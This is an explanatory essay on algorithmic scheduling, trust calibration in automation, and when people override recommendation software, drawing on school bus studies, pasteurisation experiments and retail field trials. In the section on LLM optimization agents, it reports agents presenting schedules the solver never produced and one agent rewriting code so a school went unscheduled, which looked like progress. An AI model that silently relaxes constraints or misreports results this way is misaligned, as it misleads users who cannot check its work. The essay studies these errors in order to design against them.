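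The resulting plan did very well on its own objectives. The share of secondary students starting after 8:00 would rise from 27% to over 94%, and the share of elementary students dismissed after 4:00 would fall from 33% to 15%, according to Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). About 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would start between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the existing schedule, white students were the most likely to start in that hour, and only 39% of them did. The district expected to save up to $15 million a year.

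To achieve this, the plan changed the start times of 84% of the city's 125 schools. Seventeen elementary schools would move by two hours or more, and some families learned that a 9:30 start would become 7:15. The school committee approved the policy on 6 December 2017. Within weeks, nearly 9,000 people had signed a petition against the changes. Parents pointed out that an earlier start means an earlier finish, and that after-school care for two children could cost more than $700 a month. Civil rights groups objected that parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours.

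The district had left disruption to family schedules out of its objectives. Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the new times on 22 December. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that they had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

Michelle Wu, the president of the city council, said that no school should have to move by more than an hour from one year to the next. For an optimiser this is an easy constraint to add:

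|new start − old start| ≤ 60 minutes, for every school

It would have ruled out the 17 largest shifts, though the result would probably have been more expensive or less fair. A penalty on the average change would have protected families less well, because the average can stay low while one school moves by two hours.

Other rules also went unwritten. Ito writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the team could have limited extreme cases such as 1:30 pm dismissals. A critic at the Henderson, a school where children with and without disabilities learn together, asked whether anyone had thought of leaving it out of the reshuffle (Dorchester Reporter, *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*). People often don't mention such rules because they seem too obvious, and notice them only when a plan breaks one. Falcon's disorderly aircraft routes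 probably had the same cause. If a rule is left out of the model, whoever knows it has to override the result.

Accounts differ on why the plan failed. Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, signed a newspaper article criticising the district before he met the MIT team, but he came to think that people would have preferred the new schedule overall if they had understood what it was designed to optimise. He argued that the gains sounded vague while the losses were specific and personal. The team showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of whom were white, in a school system where about 15% of families were white.

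The photograph suggests that privileged families were defending good start times, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) also opposed the plan. Goodman puts more weight on the consultation, which reached about 10,000 people and included 17 community meetings but gave families no way to try the model for themselves. She also acknowledges that the changes may have been unacceptable however well the district explained them.

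The size of the disruption seems the best-supported explanation. The superintendent gave it as the reason, and it affected families of every background. Boston did adopt the team's bus routing plan, which eliminated close to 50 routes and saved an estimated $3–5 million a year, so the city was evidently willing to use an algorithm that did not change school hours.

### San Francisco's spreadsheet

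Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, two members of the Boston team, tried a different method when San Francisco's school district asked for help in December 2020. They used a much simpler estimate of transport costs, which cut the time for each run from 30 minutes to tens of seconds, according to UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school. They and their colleague Zhen Lian could then generate thousands of schedules with acceptable costs. They put these into a Google spreadsheet, where policymakers ticked boxes to add constraints and saw the best remaining options.

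Lian describes a chicken-and-egg dilemma in which policymakers understand the aims but can't solve the optimisation problem, while researchers can solve it but don't know enough about the policy. If every new idea has to pass between the two groups, each spends much of its time waiting for the other. In the researchers' mathematical model of this exchange, making the groups less dependent on each other helps more than making either one faster. They conclude that improving interactive tools is a better investment than speeding up algorithms. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the spreadsheet needed a fast algorithm behind it.

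The district changed to three standard start times in August 2021. Delarue, Lian and Martin's *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports savings of more than $5 million a year across 133 schools. The disruption was smaller than in Boston's plan. The district's May announcement listed 48 schools with no change and 15 that would move by an hour or more (SFUSD, 2021).

Accounts differ on who explored the options. Drossman, Martin and colleagues write that principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators used the tools. The original study's abstract mentions only policymakers, and INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) refers to district leaders. The district sent its survey to elementary school families and staff in late April 2022, eight months after the new times took effect (SFUSD, 2022). The evidence that officials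 explored the trade-offs is therefore stronger than the evidence that families did.

INFORMS, an association for operations research, says the survey covered nearly 28,000 people and that a majority approved of the changes. Patel (2023) analysed 6,304 responses in *Surprise?*, a student project on the survey, and found an average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5. School response rates ran from under 10% to almost 50%, so INFORMS's total may include people who received the survey but didn't answer. Parents whose school had their first-choice start time averaged 4.09, while those with their third choice averaged 1.84. Exploring the trade-offs helped the district find a schedule it could adopt, but some families still lost out.

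San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. California had passed a law requiring later starts, so the district could not keep its old timetable. Its schools were preparing to reopen after the pandemic, which had already disrupted families' routines. With only one failure and one success to compare, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the spreadsheet.

### Conversations with an optimiser

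In a spreadsheet, users can enter only the inputs its designers included. Drossman and colleagues tested a more flexible interface, a language model that takes requests in ordinary words, changes the optimisation problem, runs the solver and explains the result. They call this an *optimization agent*.

To test it on the ten-school problem, they created 436 simulated users, each of them another language model playing a parent, principal, administrator or transport coordinator. They gave each of 109 sets of preferences to four users, who differed in whether they spoke vaguely or precisely and whether they received brief or detailed feedback on how well a schedule met the preferences. Running all 436 users with eight versions of the agent produced 3,488 conversations.

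One simulated user was a parent at the José Ortega school. Her score for a schedule was the sum of three parts:

- 0.252 if Ortega starts at 7:50, or half that at 8:40
- 0.332 if the busiest slot stays within 2,500 students
- 0.416 if the average change stays within 11.5 minutes

She can't have all three. Her best possible score, 0.748, comes from schedule B in the table above, which leaves her own child's school at 9:30. No weighting of the two district-wide objectives selects schedule B, so the agent has to infer from her remarks that it should set a limit.

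The study counted a success when the user reached the best possible score. These are the results for the most successful design of agent:

| What the user could do | Best score reached |
|---|---|
| Keep the initial schedule | 8.3% |
| Send one message and receive one answer | 16.7% |
| Send one message, with instructions to share everything | 26.3% |
| Hold a conversation | 65.1% |

Conversations with this agent averaged 6.5 turns. Precise speakers succeeded 73% of the time and vague ones 57%. Even the vague speakers did far better in conversation than precise speakers did with a single message.

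The researchers attribute much of the gain to aims that emerge only when someone sees a plan. For example, a user asks for a later start, sees that too many students now start together, and only then objects to the crowding. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer found a similar pattern among real people while helping to redraw San Francisco's school zones. Stakeholders often struggled to state their preferences until they had seen zones that were possible.

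Simulated users cannot show how people discover what they want, because each one's instructions contained a complete table of preferences from the start. A real parent might change her mind, get tired, or accept a poor schedule because the agent explained it persuasively. GPT-4.1 also played both the user and the agent, and it may interpret its own phrasing more easily than a person's.

Users could also talk for up to 20 turns and score every schedule they saw, and the study kept the best one. Some of the improvement over a single exchange may come from seeing more schedules. Each user talked to the agent alone, so the experiment doesn't cover what happened in Boston, where thousands of families had incompatible wishes. The comparison between agents, which all faced the same users, is more informative than the 65% figure.

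### Errors the user cannot see

The four agent designs differed in how much freedom they had. A general-purpose chatbot that wrote its own code found the best schedule 31% of the time. It often tried schedules one by one instead of optimising, an approach that would be hopeless for a whole district. Giving it a description of the problem and a basic model raised the figure to 50%.

Converting the solver's output into a readable timetable then raised success to 55%. Without this step, the agent sometimes misread the raw numbers and presented a schedule that the solver had never produced. The user then gave feedback on that schedule, and the agent adjusted the model in response.

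Agents that wrote code could also damage the model. In one conversation, the simulated principal of Everett asked the agent to spread students out more and show a 9:30 start. The agent offered to let some schools go without a start time, to show how tight the schedule was. The principal agreed, and the agent rewrote the code so that one school, McCoppin, no longer needed a start time. A timetable that leaves out a school is useless, but the principal could not know what the code now allowed.

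Errors like this are hard to notice because they tend to look like progress. Removing a constraint never worsens the best achievable score and often improves it. With McCoppin unscheduled, its 225 students would no longer count towards any slot.

The most successful design took away the agent's ability to write code. The agent could only fix or forbid a start time for a school, change the weights, put a limit on an objective, or remove a constraint. None of these actions can leave a school without a start time. The restricted agent's advantage shrank when Drossman and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5, because the general-purpose chatbot improved to 45% while the restricted agent stayed at about 63%.

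Restrictions limit the agent to requests that its designers anticipated. Parents might want two schools to start at the same time so that siblings can travel on the same bus, but the agent has no tool for that rule. It can set both schools to start at 8:40, for example, but this rules out schedules in which both start at 7:50 or 9:30.

An agent can also misinterpret a request while keeping the model valid. If a parent asks for less disruption, the agent may cap the average change at 18 minutes when she was worried about her own school. The researchers' instructions therefore require the agent to report every limit it imposes, so that a parent who could not have found the mistake in code can read about the 18-minute cap and object. Checking whether the finished timetable is sound is harder, and a later section discusses it.

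## Trust and how it is matched to what the machine can do

An operator who cannot check a whole plan still has to decide how far to rely on the optimiser that produced it. Trust guides that decision, and it can be too high or too low. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call it *misuse* when people rely on a machine beyond its abilities, and *disuse* when they reject abilities it has.

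### What trust rests on

The psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed in 1987 that theories of trust between people could also describe trust in machines. Her central idea was *calibration*, the match between an operator's trust and the machine's *trustworthiness*, which is how well the machine performs in a given kind of situation. She wrote that a supervisor "must learn to calibrate his trust" and then use the machine accordingly (quoted in Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022, *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*).

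In later experiments with a simulated industrial process, Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and preferred manual control when they distrusted it. Operators also monitored trusted automation less, which saves effort but means they will see fewer of the errors that ought to lower their trust.

Lee and See divide the information people base their trust on into three kinds. *Performance* is what the machine does, including its record. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

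Suppose that rescheduling software has reduced delays on 50 weekdays in a row. It treats crossing times as fixed and was designed for commuter traffic. On a wet Sunday with several long freight trains, its performance record is still good, but the dispatcher has reason to doubt the software because of how it works (its process) and what it was designed for (its purpose). Lee and See argue that trust is more stable when it has several bases rather than one, although they draw mainly on research into trust between people.

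People who are inclined to trust automation do not necessarily misuse it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, in one condition, people who scored high on a test of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe appropriate trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a machine's accuracy varies widely but the operator's trust hardly changes, her trust has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. The guards in the earlier example had functional specificity, because they trusted the cameras to detect an intruder but not to identify one. An operator whose trust falls when conditions worsen has temporal specificity.

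These properties affect how many decisions are right. Suppose a decision aid is right in 90% of routine cases and 60% of cases during storms. The operator working alone is right in 80% of each, and a fifth of cases occur during storms.

Always relying on the aid: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

Relying on it only in routine cases: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%

If the operator knows her own accuracy and relies on the aid whenever she expects it to do better than she would, the results depend on her expectations as follows:

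| Accuracy she expects in routine cases | Accuracy she expects in storms | When she relies on the aid | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 84% | Always | 84% |
| 86% | 82% | Always | 84% |
| 90% | 60% | Routine cases | 88% |
| 95% | 75% | Routine cases | 88% |
| 75% | 45% | Never | 80% |

The operator in the top row correctly estimates the aid's average accuracy but does no better than someone who relies on it blindly. The operator in the next row knows that storms make the aid worse, but her resolution is too poor for this to change what she does. The operator who expects 95% and 75% overestimates the aid in both conditions but still gets the best result, because she correctly expects it to be more accurate than her own 80% outside storms and less accurate during them.

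The operator's judgment of her own ability matters as much as her judgment of the aid. In *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, Kraus et al. (2019) describe calibrated trust as a condition in which neither misuse nor disuse occurs. This holds only if the operator also knows her own ability. If she correctly expects 90% and 60% from the aid but believes that she is right 95% of the time, she will never use it, and her result will drop to 80%.

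Storms must also make up less than a third of cases for relying on the aid every time to be better than ignoring it. Constant reliance that works in summer could therefore do harm in winter, even though neither the aid nor the operator has changed.

### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published the best-known experiment on how trust changes. Yang, Schemanske and Searle describe its procedure in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. They completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. Pump faults occurred on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked properly and fell sharply after each fault.

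Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, give its coefficients, which come to

Tₜ = 0.570·Tₜ₋₁ − 0.740·Fₜ + 0.296·Fₜ₋₁ + 0.062·Pₜ − 0.013·Pₜ₋₁

Here T is trust, P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible, and t is the trial number. F is 0 when there was no fault, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 when the pump missed its setting by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35% respectively.

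Suppose performance is steady at 75%, so trust settles at 8.5. On one trial the pump is off by 35%, performance drops to 60%, and trust falls to 4.7. If everything then works normally, trust regains most of the loss on the next trial, rising to 7.7, and recovers more slowly after that, reaching 8.1 and 8.3 on the following two trials.

Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier trials to the equation did not improve its fit. The participants were inexperienced and the plant ran slowly, but Raeth and Reising wanted to predict the trust of combat pilots, so they added a longer memory, a measure of danger and a wider range of faults. They acknowledged that no experimental data supported the wider range of faults.

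Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments with the plant. Operators tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and manual control when the reverse was true.

The same fault can affect two operators differently because each compares their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. If a fault lowers both operators' trust from 8 to 6, the one with a self-confidence of 5 keeps the pump on automatic, while the one with a self-confidence of 7 switches to manual.

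Lee's statistical model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. The model also included each person's general bias towards manual or automatic control, so these figures can't be attributed to trust alone. That bias may also have changed since the 1990s. In a later replication of Muir and Moray's experiments, operators used automatic control more often than manual control, contrary to the original pattern.

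### Why experience may not calibrate trust

An operator may work with a machine for some time without learning how badly it performs in certain conditions, because those conditions are often rare. In the storm example, she would see about five storms in her first 25 cases. An aid with 60% accuracy has about a one in three chance of getting at least four of the five right, and many operators would therefore conclude that it was at least as good as they were.

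In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, people lost more trust when an automated aid failed than they gained when it succeeded. The 75 participants saw 150 pictures and were later tested on 40 pairs, each containing a picture they had seen and a new one. For each pair, they chose the picture they thought they had seen, received the aid's suggestion, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

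Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Suppose someone wants to know whether an aid is 90% or 60% accurate. A success is 1.5 times as likely from the better aid, while a failure is four times as likely from the worse one, so a failure should change her mind more than a success.

The participants' trust also depended on whether their own answers were right. When the aid was wrong, trust fell further if the participant's final answer was also wrong. A dispatcher who catches a bad recommendation may therefore lose less trust in the aid than one who lets it through, although the aid made the same mistake in both cases. When the aid was right, trust rose more if the participant's first choice had been wrong. This reaction is easier to defend, because a picture that the participant first got wrong was probably difficult.

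Everyone in that experiment received feedback after each trial. In many jobs, however, people learn whether the machine was right only if they act. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan modelled this problem mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023). Their example is a doctor who decides whether to perform a biopsy. If she doesn't perform one, she doesn't find out whether the machine's advice was correct.

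The same problem could arise in a power company where an engineer uses software to decide which transformers to open for inspection. The software may be good, flagging 90% of defective units and 10% of sound ones, or poor, flagging 60% of defective units and 30% of sound ones. Her own judgment is better than the poor software but worse than the good software. She learns nothing about a unit that stays closed unless it fails.

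Each time she opens a unit, she compares how likely each version of the software was to give the answer she received. A correct flag multiplies the odds that she has the good version by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A false alarm divides them by 0.3/0.1 = 3. The table shows the results over 1,000 units if she opens every unit the software flags and no others.

| | Good version, 10% of units defective | Poor version, 70% of units defective |
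|---|---|---|
| Correct flags (she sees these) | 90 | 420 |
| False alarms (she sees these) | 90 | 90 |
| Sound units correctly left closed (unseen) | 810 | 210 |
| Defective units missed (unseen) | 10 | 280 |
| Her belief that she has the good version | Falls | Rises |

With the good version, she sees as many false alarms as correct flags, and each pair halves the odds she gives to having the good version. She never sees the 810 units it was right to leave closed. Eventually she loses confidence and opens units on her own judgment, including some that the software had cleared. She now sees its correct clearances, and her confidence returns. She then goes back to following the software, and De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends.

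With the poor version, the correct flags outweigh the false alarms, and the 280 missed defects stay hidden. Depending on luck, she may become permanently convinced that the software is better than she is, or early disappointments may lead her to rely on herself, discover its misses and learn the truth.

The share of defective units determines whether she is at risk. For a version that flags a share α of defective units and a share φ of sound ones, the break-even share p satisfies

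p·α·ln 1.5 = (1 − p)·φ·ln 3

This means the endless cycle occurs with the good version when up to 23% of units are defective. With the poor version, she can become wrongly convinced when more than 58% are defective. Between 23% and 58%, she learns the truth about either version.

In the model, the engineer can fall into a cycle of overriding good software year after year without any prejudice against it, so her overrides don't necessarily show that she dislikes algorithms. The same kinds of failure still occur when a moderate bias against the software is added.

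The result depends on the decision-maker learning in a particular way. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes her as rational, but she overlooks some evidence. When 10% of units are defective, half of the units the good version flags are defective, compared with 18% for the poor version. An engineer who kept track of that share would soon know which version she had. The model therefore applies to people who judge each verified case separately and ignore how it came to their attention. That is a plausible mistake, though the proofs can't establish how common it is.

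In the ESMT Berlin press release *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), Gurkan recommended learning from machines constantly rather than selectively. The engineer could do this by opening a random one in 20 of the units the software clears. She would have to count each one 20 times to represent the others, and would spend time opening equipment that is mostly sound.

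### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Yang and colleagues used two, with 12 and 8 items, and also had participants rate their trust after every trial. A final questionnaire can't show when trust changed, while frequent ratings interrupt the work and would be impractical for a controller handling traffic.

Different trust questionnaires may not measure the same thing. One popular scale, which Jian and colleagues developed in 2000, treats trust and distrust as separate factors. A later scale follows Lee and See's account of trust as based on performance, process and purpose. Researchers who analysed data from several experiments found that scores on the two scales were only weakly related.

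Researchers can instead infer trust from behaviour, such as how often people accept recommendations and how quickly they respond. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) did this with an online game. Participants searched 15 buildings per mission for gunmen, who were present half the time. A robot inspected each building first and recommended light or heavy armour, and participants then chose which to wear. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but participants in light armour lost another 20 seconds if they met gunmen. The robot was right 70% of the time, but participants did not know this figure.

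In a model fitted to data from 196 participants, each person is in a state of high or low trust. People with high trust accept the recommendation 97.9% of the time, and people with low trust reject it 99.7% of the time, so the estimated state of trust shows little more than whether the person complied.

The timings in the game show why that is a problem. When the robot recommends light armour, there is a 30% chance that gunmen are present. Light armour then takes an average of 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds, while heavy armour always takes 7. Without other information, a participant who knew the robot's exact accuracy should wear heavy armour every time, accepting every recommendation of heavy armour and rejecting every recommendation of light armour. In the model, this would register as trust that keeps rising and falling, even though her opinion of the robot had not changed.

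Questionnaire answers about trust also differ from behaviour because reliance depends on things other than trust, such as time pressure and self-confidence. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, report that researchers often confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance. They describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which giving people information about an expert system improved their estimates of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

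The overall rate of reliance is a poor measure of calibration. Two operators in the storm example might both follow the aid in 80% of cases, but one who follows it in all routine cases and no storms is right 88% of the time, while one who follows it in a random 80% of cases is right 83.2% of the time. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to record separately how often each follows the aid when it is strong and when it is weak.

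### Showing confidence and warning of weak conditions

The simplest way to improve calibration is to tell operators how accurate the machine is. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of a combat identification aid, in which participants who knew its reliability trusted and relied on it more than those who did not. But an average only helps operators decide whether to use the aid at all. Cancro and colleagues point out that a supervisor who knows a machine was 99% accurate in testing still cannot tell whether the present case is the one in 100 that it gets wrong. In the storm example, an operator who knows only the 84% average will rely on the aid every time.

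A confidence figure for each case would be more useful than an overall one, but researchers use "confidence" to mean different things. Cancro and colleagues compare two studies that seem to agree that confidence information helps. Zhang and colleagues used the term for the machine's past performance on similar cases, while McGuirl and Sarter used it for how closely the present case matched the machine's training data.

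The distinction matters most in unusual conditions. If the aid's designers estimated its accuracy from routine cases, it may display 90% confidence during a storm, and the operator would then rely on it when she should not. Cancro and colleagues therefore recommend showing both the machine's confidence and how far the case lies from the training data. When that distance is large, the operator should disregard the confidence figure.

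A warning of weak conditions does not have to be perfect. Suppose one appears in 80% of storms and also, mistakenly, in 10% of routine cases, and the operator decides for herself whenever it appears. She would be right 86.4% of the time, which is more than half of the possible improvement from 84% to 88%. In general, if the warning appears in a share h of storms and a share f of routine cases, the gain over always relying on the aid is

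0.2 × 0.2 × h − 0.8 × 0.1 × f = 0.04h − 0.08f

The warning is worth having only if it appears more than twice as often in storms as in routine cases. False warnings have a large effect on this calculation because routine cases are more common than storms. The calculation assumes that the operator obeys the warning, but she may stop if many warnings are false.

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to provide what Lee and See call process information. Cancro and colleagues found several kinds of explanation, including showing which inputs most influenced a recommendation, displaying a similar past case, and stating what would have to change for the aid to recommend something else. Rescheduling software might report that it would recommend sending the express first if the freight train were ten minutes later.

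An explanation improves calibration only if it helps the operator distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. In the storm example, an operator with well-matched trust decides for herself in storms and is right 80% of the time. Suppose the aid adds explanations that convince her for 90% of its right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. If she follows the aid whenever she is convinced, then out of every 100 storm cases she accepts 54 right recommendations and 32 wrong ones. She decides the other 14 herself and gets about 11 right, so her accuracy in storms falls from 80% to about 65%.

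The explanation carries some information, since recommendations she finds convincing are right 63% of the time instead of 60%. That is still well below her own 80%. The explanation would help her only if she found right recommendations convincing at least 2.7 times as often as wrong ones. Fluent explanations may not reach that ratio, because a machine that has misread the situation can still produce a plausible explanation for its wrong recommendation.

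Explanations do not always raise trust, either. Zhang and colleagues found that theirs did not seem to affect it, according to Cancro and colleagues.

Giving people evidence they can check for themselves is more promising. In the game by Akash and colleagues, the robot's report had three versions. The simplest gave only its finding and recommendation. The second added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had detected, and the third also included seven thermal images from inside the building. Participants made the best decisions with the third version and the worst with the simplest. In the images, they could sometimes see a gunman whom the robot had missed.

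In most situations, the images were also the most likely to move participants from high trust to low. The researchers regard this as better calibration because people were noticing faulty recommendations. The bare recommendation was sometimes best at keeping trust high. A designer who judged these displays by how much people trusted the robot could easily have chosen the one that led to the worst decisions.

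However, the images took time to examine, and participants responded more slowly. Seven pictures of a building are also much easier to inspect than a timetable for a whole rail network.

### Restoring trust after an error

An operator may reject the machine for too long after it fails. Raeth and Reising report that Victor Riley, who studied pilots' use of automation, observed that pilots who can do the automated task themselves turn the automation off quickly when it fails and turn it on again more slowly after it recovers.

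Whether this caution helps or harms depends on the conditions that follow. If the operator in the storm example ignores the aid for the next 20 routine cases, she can expect to make two more wrong decisions than if she had used it. If she ignores it for 20 storm cases, she can expect to make four fewer. Attempts to repair trust should therefore restore it only in conditions where the machine is reliable. Telling her that the aid erred because it cannot model high winds would lower her trust in it during storms but not on calm days. A general assurance that the problem is fixed might lead her to rely on it again in both conditions.

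She also needs a way to notice that the machine has recovered. If she turns it off, she will not see it succeed and will have no reason to trust it more. It could instead keep displaying its recommendations while she makes the decisions, so that she can compare them with what happens. Opening a sample of the transformers that the software cleared serves the same purpose.

### Adjusting the display to the operator

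The thermal images improved decisions but slowed them down, so Akash and colleagues tried showing the images only when they seemed most useful. Their program estimated each participant's trust and workload from earlier choices and response times, then selected one of the three versions of the report for the next building.

The program's choice depended on how much weight the researchers gave to correct decisions compared with quick ones. When the two had equal weight, it never showed the images. When correct decisions had a weight of 0.91 or 0.95 out of 1, it showed the images mainly to participants who seemed to have very high trust, because these participants were the most likely to accept a faulty recommendation.

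The researchers tested these policies on two more groups, of 100 and 97 participants after exclusions. All three adaptive policies fell between the simplest and fullest reports in both decision quality and speed. The policy with a weight of 0.91 led to better but slower decisions than always showing the bar without the images.

Designers could use such a policy to choose a balance between accuracy and speed. It is less clear that estimating trust helped, because a program that switched at random between the simplest and fullest reports would probably also produce intermediate results, and the experiment did not test one. The researchers also fitted their model to data from people who saw the same version throughout a mission, and they acknowledge that switching rapidly between versions may itself have effects.

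## When people follow, change or reject a recommendation

Trust influences whether an operator relies on a recommendation, but she may still reject one from software she trusts. She may have information that the software lacks, want a different result, or find the plan too awkward to carry out. The *adherence level*, the share of decisions in which the operator does what the software recommends, does not show why she rejects a recommendation.

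The reasons predict different behaviour, however. Overrides that draw on better information should improve results. People who override to save effort should do so more often when a plan is hard to carry out. People who dislike algorithms should accept the same advice more readily if they believe it came from a person.

### Packing boxes at Alibaba

In the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an algorithm sets which items workers should pack in which box and in what order. It is designed to leave as little empty space as possible. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so increased packing time.

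The researchers divide these departures into two kinds. In an *information deviation*, the worker has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. She might notice, for example, that a padded jacket squashes flat and will fit in a smaller box. In a *complexity deviation*, she cannot or will not carry out the instructions exactly. If six items fit only when each is turned a particular way, she may use a larger box instead of working out how to fit them.

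Better data about the jacket would prevent the first deviation, and easier instructions would prevent the second. To make the instructions easier to follow, Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the algorithm's instructions for those packages beforehand. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

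The trial changed the instructions but did not try to change what workers thought of the algorithm, so the drop in overrides is good evidence that some overrides happened because the task was difficult. The new instructions saved time but probably used more cardboard, because instructions that are easier to follow tend to need a larger box.

### What car parts merchants know

A US chain of car parts stores used software to flag poorly selling products for removal from particular stores. The merchants who decide what the stores stock rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). To test whether the merchants were right, the company ran a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, following their decisions in some stores and ignoring them in others chosen at random.

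Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides raised profitability for products new to the market, by more than 23% according to George Mason University, but the overall result was negative because most of the products were older.

The software forecast demand from data such as local car registrations, weather and each product's history, but a new part has little history. Manufacturers see demand early because dealers handle repairs while a car is under warranty and buy the parts directly from them. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers often exchange such information, which gives merchants another source.

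That explanation is plausible, but a simpler one also fits the trial. Every override meant keeping a product that the software had flagged for removal. If the software was flagging too many new products, a merchant who kept all of them would have raised profits without knowing which ones would sell.

A later trial at a spare parts chain helps to separate these possibilities. Merchants could change the demand forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm, which then calculated what to stock. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found that allowing these changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software.

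The study's web appendix, which covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants, examines whether the merchants changed the right forecasts. Suppose the software forecasts ten sales too many for one part and ten too few for another. A merchant who lowers the first forecast by six and raises the second by six cuts the average squared error from 100 to 16. Changes of the same size in random directions would increase it to 136 on average. In general, if ε is the software's error and η is the merchant's change,

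variance of the remaining error = var(ε) + var(η) + 2·cov(ε, η)

Every change adds variance, so changes reduce the variance overall only if cov(ε, η) is below −½·var(η). In the trial, var(η) was about 2,361, so the threshold was about −1,181. The covariance was −2,065, which means the changes did reduce the variance. The average change was only 0.32, so the merchants were not just raising or lowering all the forecasts. A rule such as raising the forecast for every new product could still account for part of the improvement.

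The benefit varied greatly between types of product:

| Products | Squared forecast error, software alone | Squared forecast error, with merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| New (521 products) | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established (16,955 products) | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Higher-margin half | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Lower-margin half | 2.18 | 2.69 |

The increase in the bottom row is small enough to be due to chance. Almost all of the net gain in profit came from the fifth of products with the highest margins, and the merchants' changes reduced profits on some low-margin products. Yet the merchants changed the forecasts for about four in five established products, whether the margin was high or low. They evidently had useful knowledge about some products but also overrode the software on many others.

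The merchants in the two trials intervened at different points, but they were also making different decisions, so the comparison doesn't prove that correcting an optimiser's inputs works better than changing its output. Correcting inputs could work better because a merchant who changes a forecast supplies what she knows about demand, and the algorithm still does the calculation.

Changes to forecasts are generally less successful than they were in this trial. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of products. Upward changes were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward changes usually helped, especially large ones.

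### Aims, habits and workload

Some people override a recommendation because they want something that the software does not measure. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, studied almost a million forecasting decisions at a Central European bakery chain and interviewed its staff. The bakers overruled the software partly because of what they could see and sense around them, and partly for reasons of craft that had little to do with economic efficiency. A baker might, for instance, bake extra loaves so that the shelves don't look bare before closing time, which would be classed as a mistake in a study that measured only profit.

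At Zara, the Spanish clothing chain, a difference in aims is a less likely explanation. The company's software recommends weekly price cuts during clearance sales to maximise revenue, and the managers who set prices for each country earned bonuses in proportion to revenue. In a 2008 pilot, the software increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. But *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that adherence to the recommendations in the winter 2010 sales was 61.0% in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries with franchises.

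When managers overrode the software, it was mostly to cut prices further. The median recommendation was to leave the price alone, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20%. Before they had the software, managers had reduced prices whenever stock looked likely to outlast the sale, which does not always earn the most. Suppose a store has 100 coats left and could sell 60 at €40 or 90 at €25. The lower price clears more coats but brings in €2,250 instead of €2,400.

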